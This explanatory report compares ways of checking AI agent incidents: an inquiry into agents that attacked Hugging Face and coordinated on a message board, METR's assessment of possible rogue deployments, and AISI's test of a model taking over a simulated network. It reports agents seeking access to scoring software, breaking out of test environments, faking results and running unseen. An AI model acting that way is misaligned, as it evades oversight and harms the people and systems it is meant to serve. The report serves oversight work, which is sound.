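Human readers can also measure the software's mistakes. Suppose the software checks 100,000 runs and flags 500, and the readers confirm that 400 of those are incidents. They then read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,500 dismissed runs and find two more incidents. This suggests that the software missed about 200 incidents and found only about two thirds of the total. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700, and the report should give that range.

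Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with them on seven questions, including one it had asked to add. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so they could not test whether it would do the same again. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it let them quote thirty passages of raw reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

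The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and also covers what the company had still not disclosed. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

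The investigators' central finding is solid, because the message board and the transcripts are separate records that support each other, and a few clear examples are enough to establish that agents cooperated. The percentages are less reliable. AI analysts tagged 97 of 100 agents as wanting information about the scoring software or access to it, but the investigators had no time to inspect those labels carefully. Some other counts came from as few as ten transcripts, and a random sample of ten would miss a behaviour shared by 5% of agents about 60% of the time.

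The Decoder reports that, since the inquiry, METR has also called for developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not a one-off, but the count can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many runs the recorded ones came from.

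### Two other kinds of check

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers the period from 16 February to 16 March and was not a response to a single incident. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report examines whether AI agents that the companies use internally could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one.

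"Plausibly" is an accurate word for the evidence, but a department can't easily test it, because two experts could agree that something is plausible while one puts its probability at 5% and the other at 50%. The report is more useful as a reason to ask each company what its monitoring would catch. METR has since listed a second exercise, for August to October. Repeating the assessment may show whether the risk is growing, if the questions stay the same.

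AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much narrower. The model had to take control of AISI's own simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI did not need Anthropic to interpret the result, because AISI had set the task and could see whether the model had finished.

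Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can carry out the attack, but they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. That range is too wide to show whether the next model is better. AISI also pointed out that the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Frontier Risk Report | AISI's test of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
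| Question | What did the agents do in this attack, and why? | Could agents inside four companies run without people knowing? | Can this model take over a simulated network? |
| Main evidence | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI | Tests of internal models, and companies' accounts of how they use and monitor them | AISI's own observation of ten attempts |
| What remains uncertain | Whether the main model would do it again | Whether the companies' accounts were complete | Whether the attack would work against active defenders |

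The department would need to combine these methods for the access study. A test like AISI's could show whether a model can break into a server, and interviews like METR's could reveal which break-ins the company would notice. Only a random sample of the developer's actual runs, drawn from a complete list, could show how often its agents try to break in.
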